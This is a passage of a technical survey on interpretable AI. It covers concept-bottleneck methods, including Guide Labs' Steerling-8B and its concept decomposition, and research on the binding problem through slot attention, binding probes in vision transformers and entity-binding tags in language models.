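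### Who supplies the labels

Labelling every concept in every picture takes a lot of work, and many recent methods are designed to avoid it. One approach uses a language model to list the concepts and a model such as CLIP to detect which of them apply to each picture. This makes bottlenecks possible for many more tasks, but Debole and colleagues report that the resulting concepts can be much less accurate than those learned from people's labels. If the network's concept of "red" includes orange things, an explanation that mentions redness will mislead its reader even when the final answer is right.

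Their own method combines the two sources. People label a small share of the pictures, and a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates unknown values from known ones nearby, extends these labels to the rest. It measures nearness in the space of vectors that CLIP or DINOv3 computes. The similarity of two pictures a distance r apart is

α² exp(−r²/2ρ²)

where α and ρ are numbers fitted to the data. With both set to 1, a labelled picture at distance 0.5 has a similarity of 0.88, and one at distance 2 has a similarity of 0.14, so the nearer one has far more influence. The method also estimates how uncertain each concept is, which helps to choose the next labels to request. In tests on four datasets, it predicted concepts more accurately than bottlenecks with machine-made labels even when people had labelled only 1% of the data. So good concepts may need far fewer human labels than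 the original design assumed, though they still need some.

*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses no concept labels. It starts with an ordinary classifier, called the teacher, and a large dictionary of features from a sparse autoencoder. A program builds the bottleneck by repeatedly adding the feature that best accounts for the bottleneck's remaining errors relative to the teacher. A feature c scores |c·R|/|c|, where R lists those errors. For example, if the bottleneck falls short of the teacher by 1 on each of two pictures and matches it on a third, R = (1, 1, 0). A feature equally active on only the first two pictures scores 1.41, and one equally active on all three scores 1.15, so the program picks the first.

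The final training then keeps a random number of features from the start of the list and hides the rest, so the classifier learns to work with any number of them. The number needed may range from a few for an easy picture to many for a hard one. Across six image datasets and two text datasets, this gave accuracy close to the teacher's with about a tenth as many features as other bottlenecks built without labels.

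Naming comes last in this method. AI agents can test whether a feature follows colour or shape by editing pictures, which is practical for a few dozen features but not for a whole dictionary. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the names, and to check whether the classifier uses a correctly named feature for a bad reason. In the terms used earlier, this is data-driven learning followed by selection. It gives a short list of features that the classifier uses in its predictions, but users cannot specify a concept in advance.

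*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models by attaching small modules to several layers of a trained model and requiring the final prediction to use their outputs. An AI system then names the modules' units from words and passages that activate them. The adapted model performed similarly to an ordinary model at detecting abusive comments, but was less accurate at classifying emotions, especially rare ones. To test whether the prediction depends on the named units, the researchers compare the effect of switching off the units that most support an answer with that of switching off the same number at random. A large difference shows that the units matter to the answer, though it doesn't show that their names are right.

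### General concepts in early layers

An ordinary bottleneck puts all its concepts in one layer, so "animal" and "long beak" have the same status. Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, spread the concepts across the network's layers. They make a table of classes and yes-or-no attributes and compute its lattice with formal concept analysis. Each level of the lattice supplies the labels for one layer, starting with sets of attributes that many classes share and ending with sets that only one or a few have.

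The method matches levels of the lattice to layers of the network by measuring how well each layer separates the classes. For n classes, a program sorts the layer's vectors for the training pictures into n clusters and counts the different classes in each. The average count is high in early layers, which mix many classes together, and lower in later ones. Each level goes to the first layer whose average count is no larger than the average size of the level's extensions.

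In the earlier zoo table of three animals, for example, the level with "feathered egg-layers" and "fliers" has extensions of two animals each, so its average is 2. Suppose the averages in five successive layers are 3, 2.67, 2, 1.33 and 1. This level goes to the third layer, which has to predict feathers, eggs and flight. The level below contains the cardinal alone and the bat alone, so its average is 1 and it goes to the fifth layer.

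Each chosen layer gets its own small bottleneck, which is trained to predict the level's attributes and a group of classes that are still possible. The group contains every class that shares a concept on that level with the correct class. For a picture of the penguin, the group at the third layer is penguin and cardinal. For the cardinal, it is all three animals, because the cardinal belongs to both concepts. Later layers use narrower groups, and the last layer predicts the class itself.

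With real photographs the lattices are much larger, and one has 26 levels. For the white stork, Vemuri reports that the network first learned "animal" and "vertebrate", then added webbed feet and a long beak, and finally white feathers and "a baby". The "baby" entry presumably comes from the legend that storks deliver babies. An unsuitable entry like this in the table becomes a concept the network has to predict.

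Vemuri and colleagues report that the vectors form more meaningful clusters than those of other bottlenecks and that corrections work better. A person can also correct the network at several depths. The general attributes need correcting if the network has mistaken a stork for a lorry, and the specific ones if it has mistaken the stork for a heron. They choose the depth based on how serious the mistake is, and find this more effective than always correcting the same layer.

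The layers match the levels less closely than they appear to. An early layer may cluster storks with lorries because their pictures contain similar edges and textures, while the lattice groups storks with herons because both are birds. The layer's clusters and the lattice's groups can have the same average number of classes but contain different ones. "Animal" is a general concept but not a visually simple one, so a layer that mostly detects textures may be a poor place to learn it. Training with the extra labels can still help such a layer learn something about animals, and the reported results suggest that it does.

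### Building a list of 33,000 concepts

A manageable set of labels can cover birds or road vehicles, but a general language model needs concepts for nearly everything people write about. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt so far to build such concepts into training, an 8-billion-weight model from Guide Labs called Steerling-8B.

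The first step was Atlas, a system that turns documents into a list of concepts and then labels the training text with them. It starts from 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code, and divides them into passages of about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. A language model gives each passage about 10 to 15 tags. For a passage about a rare kind of Pokémon, the tags include "gaming", "shiny-mechanics", "explanatory" and "neutral". The tags cover topic, purpose and tone, and many mean nearly the same thing.

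A second program turns each tag into a vector and sorts the vectors into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" end up together. The language model then scores how well the tags in each cluster fit together, and the program removes low-scoring clusters. Each remaining cluster gets a short name and a one-sentence description. Finally, the program merges concepts with nearly identical descriptions in three rounds, requiring less similarity each time.

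| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Passages | 44 million |
| Tags, counting repeats | about 500 million |
| Different tags | 14 million |
| Clusters | 80,000 |
| Clusters that fit together | about 63,000 |
| Concepts after merging | 33,732 |

The labels in the final list are topics, except for about 130 that come from separate, fixed lists for tone, AI safety and mentions of demographic groups.

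The third stage trains a smaller model to label new text with concepts from the list. This model labelled about 11 billion passages, or 1.5 trillion tokens. A language model rated samples from every stage on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means the label is at least minimally present. The tags averaged 3.62, the merged concepts 3.50 and the smaller model's labels 2.94. So the labels that Steerling learned from fit the text noticeably less well than the tags used to build the list. A separate study found that people could generally recognise the concepts from their typical words.

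Guide Labs also sorted the concepts into a taxonomy, using the US Library of Congress subject classification. The concepts occupy about 2,600 of its 6,517 categories, up to nine levels deep. Science has 38% of the concepts, technology and the social sciences 15% each, and medicine 8%, which reflects the training text. The taxonomy is useful for checking which subjects the list covers, but none of the training losses uses it. It groups concepts by subject rather than by kind, just as a library shelves a book about bird migration under birds even though migration isn't a kind of bird.

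### An exact sum for every output

Before a language model chooses a token, it has a vector h for the current position, its hidden state. Normally the model multiplies h by a weight vector W_y for each possible token y, and the result, called a logit, is that token's score. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The vector k̂ comes from the known concepts, those on the Atlas list. A small network computes an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 for each known concept. Each concept also has a learned vector Kᵢ, and k̂ is the sum of these vectors weighted by their activations. The vector û works the same way for concepts that the model discovers during training and that have no names beforehand. The remainder, ε, is h − k̂ − û. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' announcement of the model, reports about 33,000 known concepts and 100,000 discovered ones.

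Multiplication by W_y distributes over a sum, so each concept contributes separately to the logit. Suppose two known concepts have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the token "cardinal" has the weights (2, 1), and the hidden state is (1.6, 0.8). The first concept then contributes 1.6 × 2 = 3.2 to the logit for "cardinal", and the second contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

| Part | Vector | Contribution to the logit |
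|---|---|---|
| "Songbirds", activation 0.9 | (0.9, 0) | 1.8 |
| "Colours", activation 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Discovered concepts | (0.6, 0.1) | 1.3 |
| Remainder | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.4 |
| Total | (1.6, 0.8) | 4.0 |

Setting the activation of "songbirds" to 0 without changing the other parts lowers the logit from 4.0 to 2.2. This is the same operation as correcting a score in a picture bottleneck. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts are active at a position, so a reader has to inspect at most 160 contributions and the remainder.

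The sum is exact because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so it would be exact even if the concepts contributed nothing. The useful evidence is the share the concepts contribute, which Guide Labs measures separately. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version with no remainder, in which every prediction had to go through known or discovered concepts. In later tests on a smaller model, leaving out the remainder reduced ability enough that Guide Labs kept the remainder.

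Steerling generates text by starting with a block of 64 hidden tokens and filling them in one at a time, in any order, whereas most language models write tokens in sequence. Its designers chose this method partly because a concept often covers a phrase rather than a single token.

### Four losses

Nothing in the sum itself makes the activation for "songbirds" respond to songbirds. Training does this by adding up four losses.

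The first is the usual one for the model's type, which falls when it predicts hidden tokens correctly. The second ties the known concepts to their labels. Atlas labels whole passages, so a label doesn't identify the tokens that express the concept. The training program therefore combines the activations over the hidden tokens t of a passage into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

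P = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.64. If the passage has the label, the loss is −ln 0.64, or 0.45, and a higher activation at any token would lower it. But the formula doesn't require the concept to be at any particular token, so an activation of only 0.01 at each of 150 tokens gives a probability of 0.78. The loss also treats an unlabelled concept as absent, although the labelling model may have missed it.

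The third loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce the part of h that the correctly labelled concepts don't explain, which keeps the remainder small. The fourth penalises correlation between k̂ and û, so that the discovered concepts don't duplicate the known ones. Both losses adjust only the part of the network that computes the discovered concepts.

Early in training, the model's guesses about concepts are poor, so the program replaces them with the correct labels. It does this every time at first and gradually less often, which also limits leakage. In the last third of the main training run, as the model relied more on its own guesses and the program hid more of the text, the known and discovered parts began to overlap. A shorter second stage of training with a revised penalty partly corrected this overlap.

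Although the sum was exact, the model was hard to control. Guide Labs tried to steer it by adding a concept's vector to the hidden states in earlier layers, but about a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the steering. On a scale from 0 to 2, steered text scored 1.07 for expressing the intended concept and 0.97 for quality, while text from a prompt that asked for the concept scored 0.91 and 1.59. The model had not been trained with these added vectors, so the second stage included training with them. This raised the scores for steered text to 1.25 and 1.06, but its quality was still well below that of prompted text.

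### The cost of the concepts

To measure how much the concept layers raise the loss, Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes with and without them, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They did this for the usual kind of language model, which predicts the next token, and for Steerling's kind. They found the model size with the lowest loss L at each amount of computing power C, then fitted a power law, L = aC^α, to those losses. A more negative α means the loss falls faster as computing power grows.

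| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts | Fall in loss per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 | 4.1% without, 4.7% with |
| Steerling's type | −0.053 | −0.072 | 3.6% without, 4.9% with |

Models with concepts improve slightly faster with scale than models without them, which supports the claim that the performance lost by adding concepts doesn't grow with model size. In earlier experiments, Ismail and colleagues had found that the two kinds of model improved at nearly the same rate, and they called the loss a "fixed tax".

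The faster improvement probably comes from the fixed length of the concept list rather than from a benefit of concepts. The list is the same length at every model size, so the concept layers make up about 89% of a model with 10 million weights but only 4% of Steerling. Most of the smallest models' weights go to a list they can hardly use, which raises their loss and makes the later improvement look steeper. Madsen and colleagues give this explanation. They also used the small models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling. The actual loss was close but slightly worse, at 2.72.

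The quality of the concepts also improved with scale. Larger models predicted the labels better and kept the known and discovered parts more separate, while more training text brought each concept's vector closer to words that fit its name. The forecast for separation is less reliable than the others. Steerling scored 1.55 on a measure of separation where lower is better. That was better than the 2.16 one fit had predicted, but worse than the 0.62 predicted by a second fit, which treated model size and amount of text separately. The score rose to 2.86 after Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions.

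The full-size comparison is with other developers' models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The next table gives average scores over seven tests for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
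| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not tested |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The six other base models average 57.8, so Steerling is about 11% below them, consistent with Guide Labs' claim that it comes within roughly 10%. The gap is 26% for the instruction-following versions. All these competitors date from early 2025 or before. The table can't show how much the concepts reduce performance, because the models also differ in training text and design, and Steerling's text contained little mathematics and code. The paired experiments on small models are better evidence of that effect. Steerling does show that a model of this size can learn tens of thousands of named concepts during training and still be useful.

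### Other places to put concepts

Concepts can go in parts of a language model other than a layer near the output. Shani sorts the options by the stage at which concepts enter and by whether they come from the model itself or an outside source, such as a knowledge graph.

| Stage | Concepts from the model | Concepts from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Predict a meaning that several wordings share | Add facts about things or word senses during training |
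| Architecture | Bottleneck with concepts the model supplies | Bottleneck with concepts people define, or layers joined to a knowledge graph |
| Generating text | Group possible next words by concept | Let a graph guide the reasoning |
| After training | Find features with a sparse autoencoder | Check the output against a graph |

Models still rarely use concepts when generating text, which Shani finds surprising because a model could work with whole ideas there before choosing words. Researchers had been adding outside knowledge, such as facts about people and places, to language models for years under names other than "concept". Each stage has its own drawbacks. Changing the objective takes fairly little work but leaves the inside of the model hard to interpret. Changing the architecture makes concepts easy to find and edit but requires more rebuilding, and working with concepts during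 generation slows the model down.

Steerling doesn't fully fit either column. Its known concepts come from outside the model, but another language model supplied the tags and names, so they aren't human-made as a knowledge graph can be. Its discovered concepts come from its own training. Shani warns that fixing a list of concepts too early may erase distinctions a model would otherwise have learned, and discovered concepts are one way to reduce that risk.

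Concept-level objectives change what counts as a correct prediction without changing the architecture. An ordinary language model learns to predict the exact next token. If the text has "redbird", an informal name for the cardinal, and the model gives "redbird" a probability of 0.1 and "cardinal" 0.6, the loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30, even though the two names for the bird have a combined probability of 0.7. A simple concept-level objective counts both words as correct, so the loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. Iyer and colleagues, including Shani, proposed objectives of this kind in *Beyond Tokens* (2026). According to Shani, such objectives have made models more robust and brought them closer to people's judgements. They teach a model that two wordings share a meaning, which is useful for forming concepts, but they don't tie that meaning to any particular feature.

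"Large concept models", which Barrault and colleagues introduced in 2024, use the word "concept" differently. They work with vectors for whole sentences instead of tokens, and call each vector a concept. "The cardinal chased the jay" would be a single concept, with no separate place for the cardinal, the jay or the chase. Shani similarly notes that when models merge tokens into larger units to save computing time, those units needn't match any human concept.

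### How much of the scheme these systems build

Chang wanted features tied to concepts, instances and attributes, with links between them. The systems with named concepts differ most in their attributes and links.

| System | Concepts | Instances | Attributes | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic bottleneck | one unit each | none | no grouping of values | none |
| Debole and colleagues | one or more units each | none | exclusive values, such as colours | none |
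| Vemuri and colleagues | units at several depths | none | yes-or-no properties | lattice, used in training |
| Steerling-8B | one vector each | none | a few labels, such as tone | taxonomy, not used in training |

The concept level is the best developed, but the meaning of "concept" has changed. Chang's concept "bird" covers birds, whereas a Steerling concept such as "songbirds" covers passages of text about songbirds. These passages are not themselves birds, and one about a cardinal might discuss the bird's diet, its song or a baseball team named after it. Topics are sensible concepts for a language model, which has to track what a text is about, but a graph of topics wouldn't support the inferences that Chang wanted from "is a" links.

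Unit names often leave attributes implicit. Vemuri's team describes a duck by "white body", "flat yellow bill" and "orange legs". Each phrase combines a part of the bird with one or more values, so the network doesn't represent yellow and orange as values of the same attribute, colour. This increases the number of units needed, as does giving features permanent owners in Chang's plan. Ten parts and ten colours need 100 combined units, whereas shared units would need only 20 and some way to bind colours to parts.

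The lack of binding matters even more for whole birds, because none of these systems represents instances. A bottleneck has one unit for "red", however many birds the photograph contains, so its scores for the cardinal and the jay are as ambiguous as the four-word list. A person can correct the "red" score from 0.3 to 1, but can't specify which of the two birds is red.

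## Tying features to individual things

For the photograph of the two birds, a network has to record that the red belongs to the cardinal and the blue to the jay. This binding problem is difficult because the network has to make new links between features and objects for each picture, and the next one may show five birds or a fire engine.

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates the binding problem with a red apple and a green pear, which together activate the same colour and shape units as a green apple and a red pear. Greff and colleagues attribute this to how networks route information. Which units influence which others depends mostly on the weights, which stay fixed after training, but the correct grouping of features changes with every input.

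"On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks" divides the problem into segregation, representation and composition. Segregation means dividing the raw input into things, for example by working out which pixels in an image belong to a red bird and which to a blue one. Representation means keeping each thing's features together and apart from the others, in a format that all things share. Composition means using the separate things to reach conclusions, such as that the red bird is to the left of the blue one. A system that outlines both birds perfectly has solved only segregation, and may still mix up their features or fail to work out how the birds are related.

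### Kinds and individuals

Marcus (2001), in *The Algebraic Mind*, argued that multilayer perceptrons, networks built only from plain layers of weights, represent kinds but not individuals. Their input units stand for properties or categories, such as "has four legs" or "cat". Two cats with the same properties, Felix and Morris, therefore produce identical activations, whether shown separately or together. Making the units more active for two cats than for one doesn't solve this if activation also expresses confidence, because two cats detected with confidence 0.5 each would produce the same activation as one cat detected with confidence 1.

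Marcus argues that adding a unit for Felix would not solve the problem, because a unit that detects a Felix-like shape would also respond to Felix's twin. A unit that responded to Felix alone, even in disguise, would need some other mechanism to keep track of him, and that mechanism, rather than the unit, would be identifying him.

An experiment by Cristina Sorrentino shows what tracking an individual involves. Three-year-olds saw a toy bear in a bib and heard "This is Zavy". The experimenter then moved the bear, took off its bib and put the bib on an identical bear placed where the first had been. When asked which one was Zavy, the children pointed to the first bear. Marcus trained a multilayer perceptron on the same task, and its unit for "Zavy" was more active for the second bear. One would expect this from a network that learns which properties go with a word, because the second bear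 had the bib and position that went with "Zavy" during training.

Knowledge of individuals also affects knowledge of kinds. Marcus imagines living alone with a three-legged dog. Suppose the owner has seen this dog 1,000 times and 50 four-legged dogs once each. The average number of legs is 3.05 over sightings but 3.98 over dogs. People seem to average over dogs. In a study that Marcus describes, repeated drawings of the same animal influenced people's idea of a category more if they believed that each drawing showed a different animal. A network that computes a prototype from photographs, as iCaRL does, averages over sightings unless something records which photographs show the same individual.

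Babies seem to distinguish individual objects before they can talk. Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues showed four-month-olds a rod that went behind one screen, and then an identical rod that came out from behind another, with nothing visible in the gap between the screens. When the screens were removed, the babies looked longer at a single rod than at two, which suggests that they expected two. Marcus uses such results to argue against networks that predict only what will be visible next. If someone secretly swaps a cup for an identical one, the visible features don't change, so the network's input is the same as if the original cup had stayed.

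Marcus proposes keeping a separate record for each individual. In one model of infant behaviour, each record holds an object's properties and an arbitrary number that identifies the object, so the number stays the same when the properties change. These records resemble the rows in the table of the two birds. Marcus considers them too rigid to model people, who can add a new kind of fact about someone at any time. Marcus never meant the criticism to cover all neural networks, and later designs added something like records.

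### How slot attention works

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known of these designs. A slot is a vector reserved for one object. All slots have the same format and any slot can hold any object, so no slot is specific to a category such as birds.

An ordinary image network first turns the picture into one feature vector xᵢ per location, with information about position added. The slots sⱼ start as random draws from a single learned distribution. The program then computes a score for every pair of location and slot:

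Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D

Here k and q are learned linear maps into a space of D dimensions. A softmax over the slots turns the scores at each location into shares:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)

The shares at a location add up to 1, so the slots compete for it. Ordinary attention makes each slot's weights add up to 1 over the locations instead, which would allow every slot to concentrate on the cardinal and none on the jay. Each slot then takes a weighted mean of what it won:

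uⱼ = Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ v(xᵢ) / Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ

where v is another learned map. A small recurrent network combines uⱼ with the slot's old vector to produce the new one, and the process repeats, three times in the original design.

In this example, three locations each have two features, redness and blueness, and two slots start at (1, 0) and (0, 1). To keep the numbers simple, it leaves out the learned maps and the division by √D, and replaces each slot directly with its weighted mean.

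| Location | Features | Scores for slots 1 and 2 | Share of slot 1 | Share of slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal's wing | (2, 0) | 2 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Cardinal's tail, in bluish shade | (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Jay's back | (0, 2) | 0 and 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Slot 1's shares total 1.73, and its new vector is (1.86, 0.56). Slot 2's new vector is (0.61, 1.60). In the next round, slot 1's shares of the three locations are 0.92, 0.81 and 0.11, so the division between the birds is sharper. The random start is necessary because two slots that began with the same vector would get equal shares of every location and stay identical.

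A slot comes to correspond to a bird through training, not from the formulas alone. In the unsupervised version, a decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask marking where that picture should appear. The program combines the pictures according to their masks, and the loss is the squared difference between the result and the original image. A slot can hold only so much information, and an object's parts usually appear together, so rebuilding one object per slot tends to be the easiest way to lower the loss.

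Locatello and colleagues tested this on simple artificial scenes. CLEVR6 scenes contain up to six rendered solids, Multi-dSprites has flat coloured shapes, and Tetrominoes has blocks like those in Tetris. The score measures how well the masks match the true objects, ignoring the background. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Method | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
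|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
| IODINE (2019) | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| MONet (2019) | 96.2 | 90.4 | not given |
| Multilayer perceptron in place of slot attention | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

The 99.5 score excludes one of five training runs, in which the model cut the pictures into stripes. Slot attention was about as accurate as the best earlier methods or better, and it trained on CLEVR6 in about a day, while IODINE needed a week on the same hardware. A plain network that wrote its output into a fixed sequence of slots did far worse (last row), which supports Marcus. Slot attention still scored 98.5 on greyscale CLEVR6, so colour wasn't essential, but it scored only 69.4 on white shapes on a black background, where overlapping shapes merge into one patch.

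A model trained on scenes of up to six objects also worked on scenes of up to ten when given more slots. Unneeded slots mostly stayed empty. The model could use extra slots because all slots share the same weights and format, unlike units permanently assigned to particular objects.

### From coloured blocks to realistic scenes

Locatello's team expected the method to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures. A model trained to rebuild pixels is rewarded for reproducing every leaf behind a bird, even though those details are irrelevant to dividing the picture into objects. DINOSAUR, a later method, therefore rebuilds the features that a pretrained DINO network computes from the picture. These features vary less within an object than raw pixels do, so they are easier for the slots to rebuild. SlotDiffusion uses features from an image generator in a similar way.

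*ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two remaining weaknesses. Slots still depend too much on low-level features and too little on what things are, and training can't adjust the underlying image network because the slots need a stable target to reconstruct. The paper reports that adding modules to address both weaknesses improves several slot models on artificial and real pictures. FT-DINOSAUR avoids the second weakness by adjusting one copy of the network while a separate copy supplies the target.

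In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) question whether slots are worth improving. They compared slot methods with segmentation models, which outline every object in a picture, on two sets of artificial scenes of scanned objects, such as household items, on detailed backgrounds. Movi-C has 3 to 10 objects per scene and Movi-E has 11 to 23. The table gives the average overlap, in percent, between each object and the mask that fits it best.

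| Method | Type | Movi-C | Movi-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | slots | 34.5 | 24.2 |
| SlotDiffusion | slots | 43.6 | 26.4 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | slots | 44.2 | 29.9 |
| HQES | segmentation | 65.4 | 63.8 |
| SAM | segmentation | 73.5 | 69.7 |

On the crowded scenes, the segmentation models fit the objects more than twice as well as the best slot method. The gap is smaller on a measure that covers only whether pixels are grouped correctly, where FT-DINOSAUR scores 71.1 and HQES scores 87.2. This suggests that the slots often capture roughly the right objects but with inaccurate edges.

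The comparison is uneven because segmentation models learn from pictures with objects already outlined, while slot methods have to discover objects without outlines. Rubinstein and colleagues see no reason to do without outlines when they are available. There is even less reason to do so in concept-driven learning, which already relies on specified concepts and labels. HQES needed only 151,000 training pictures, compared with 11 million for SAM.

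Once the objects have outlines, a program can cut each one out, place it on a grey background, enlarge it and pass it to an ordinary network such as CLIP. Each object then has its own vector. In the example of the two birds, the red cardinal has one vector and the blue jay has another, so it is clear which bird each feature belongs to.

This covers segregation and much of representation, but enlarging the cut-out removes the bird's size and position, which the program has to record separately. It also removes any interaction between the bird and its surroundings. Composition remains unsolved, and so does choosing which of many objects matters for a task, which Rubinstein's team calls a key challenge. They also point out that there is little evidence for some claimed benefits of object-centred learning, such as needing fewer examples.

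### Binding without slots

Slots would also be less necessary if networks already learned to separate objects during ordinary training. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* tests this with a probe that takes the vectors of two patches and predicts whether the patches belong to the same object. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always predicted "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

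| Network | Training | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | self-supervised, comparing crops | 90.2% |
| Image classifier | labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP | captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | rebuilding hidden pixels | 76.3% |

All four are transformers, so the differences suggest that binding depends on the training objective and doesn't come automatically with the design.

The best probe multiplies features of the two patches, while a weaker one only adds them. Suppose one feature is +1 on the cardinal and −1 on the jay. The product is 1 for two patches of the same bird and −1 for patches of different birds, so its sign shows whether the patches belong to the same bird. The sum is 2 for two cardinal patches, −2 for two jay patches and 0 for a mixed pair, so no single threshold separates the mixed pair from both others. Attention also multiplies vectors, so later layers could use the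 signal.

There is some evidence that DINOv2 uses binding information, meaning information about which image patches belong to the same object. When researchers shuffled the part of each patch's vector that a probe uses to detect binding, accuracy at outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2, and DINOv2's own training loss got worse. Replacing that part with the average for the true object raised accuracy to 37.0. They caution that their method assumes a clean split between a patch's binding information and its other features, and that they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance.

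Singal measured how quickly the signal fades. For two patches of one object at a distance d, the chance that the probe assigns them to the same object is approximately

P(d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

On one collection of everyday photographs, DINOv3 had λ = 5.5 patches and c = 0.43, so the part that depends on distance shrank by 63% every 5.5 patches. The probe grouped nearby patches correctly 69% of the time, but patches more than 15 apart only 44%. On another collection, accuracy for patches of the same object was 97.5% for the smallest objects and 61.6% for the largest. Covering part of an object made no difference once Singal allowed for the object's size.

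A signal about pairs is also weaker than a slot or a record. If the cardinal's beak belongs with its breast and its breast with its tail, then its beak belongs with its tail. The probe can accept the two nearer pairs but reject the farther one, and no division of the picture into objects fits those answers. Slots come closer to such a division because each location has to be divided among them. Vision transformers therefore contain much information about objects, but some further step has to turn it into a list of individuals.

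### How language models keep people apart

The same problem occurs in text. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short passages, such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city Bob lives in. The models can't have learned the answer in training, because these facts appear only in the passage.

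Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model tags each person and the matching country with the same identifier. The activation for a country a in pair number k would then be a sum, and so would the activation for a person e:

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

In the first formula, f_A(a) holds the content, such as France, and b_A(k) is the tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

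Researchers can test this by changing the tags and leaving the content alone. They estimated the difference between the two pairs' tags, Δ = b_A(1) − b_A(0), by averaging over many passages. Adding Δ to the activation for France gives f_A(France) + b_A(1), which is France with Bob's tag, and subtracting Δ from the activation for Thailand gives Thailand with Alice's tag. The table shows how often a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights still answered according to the original passage.

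| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries' tags swapped | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People's tags swapped | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both swapped | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.00 |

Scores near 0 mean that the model consistently gave the other person's city, since guessing between the two cities would give a score of about one half. Swapping both sets of tags restored the right answers, as the hypothesis predicts. These results show that the model uses the tags, which a successful probe cannot do.

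The tags are also fairly independent of content. With three pairs, where chance accuracy is 0.33, tags taken from passages about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71 in passages about capitals. Tags from another task, which listed all the people before the countries, gave 0.87, while tags from longer biographies gave only 0.47. Feng and Steinhardt found tags in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but they also found a question-answering task for which the model used a different method.

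Chang's instance level needs a binding mechanism, such as temporary tags, for different things to share features. Language models learned to use these tags from text, without labels for individual things.

### When there are twenty people

Feng and Steinhardt studied two or three pairs at a time. Later researchers thought that the tag records a pair's place in the order, such as first or second, and that the model uses this position to find an answer. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested passages with up to twenty groups and found that order only partly explains how the model finds an answer.

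Researchers ran a model on two passages and copied its internal state at the last word of one passage into its run on the other. The question in the original passage is what Tim loves, and the question in the other is what Ann loves.

| Place | Original passage | Other passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
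| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |

After the copying, the model's answer about the original passage shows what the state contained. If the state contained "second place", the answer is jam. If it contained the name Ann, the answer is ale, which Ann loves in the original. If it contained a pointer to the answer itself, the answer is pie. The researchers call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

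The model turned out to use all three. With twenty groups, place in the order determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from neighbouring groups, so the model's record of order becomes blurred. Feng and Steinhardt had seen models confuse pairs whose tags were close together, which may be related.

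These models need the pointer because they read only from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the activation for "Tim" forms before the model reaches "tea", so it can't contain tea, and a search for tea won't lead straight to that activation. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model first has to obtain a pointer to Tim. To check that this was a pointer and not the answer itself, the researchers copied in a state whose answer, "cod", didn't appear in the original passage. The model didn't say "cod", but it did when they copied the state from one layer later, after the model had looked up the answer.

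Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of the answer in group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex [i = i_L] + w_ref [i = i_R]

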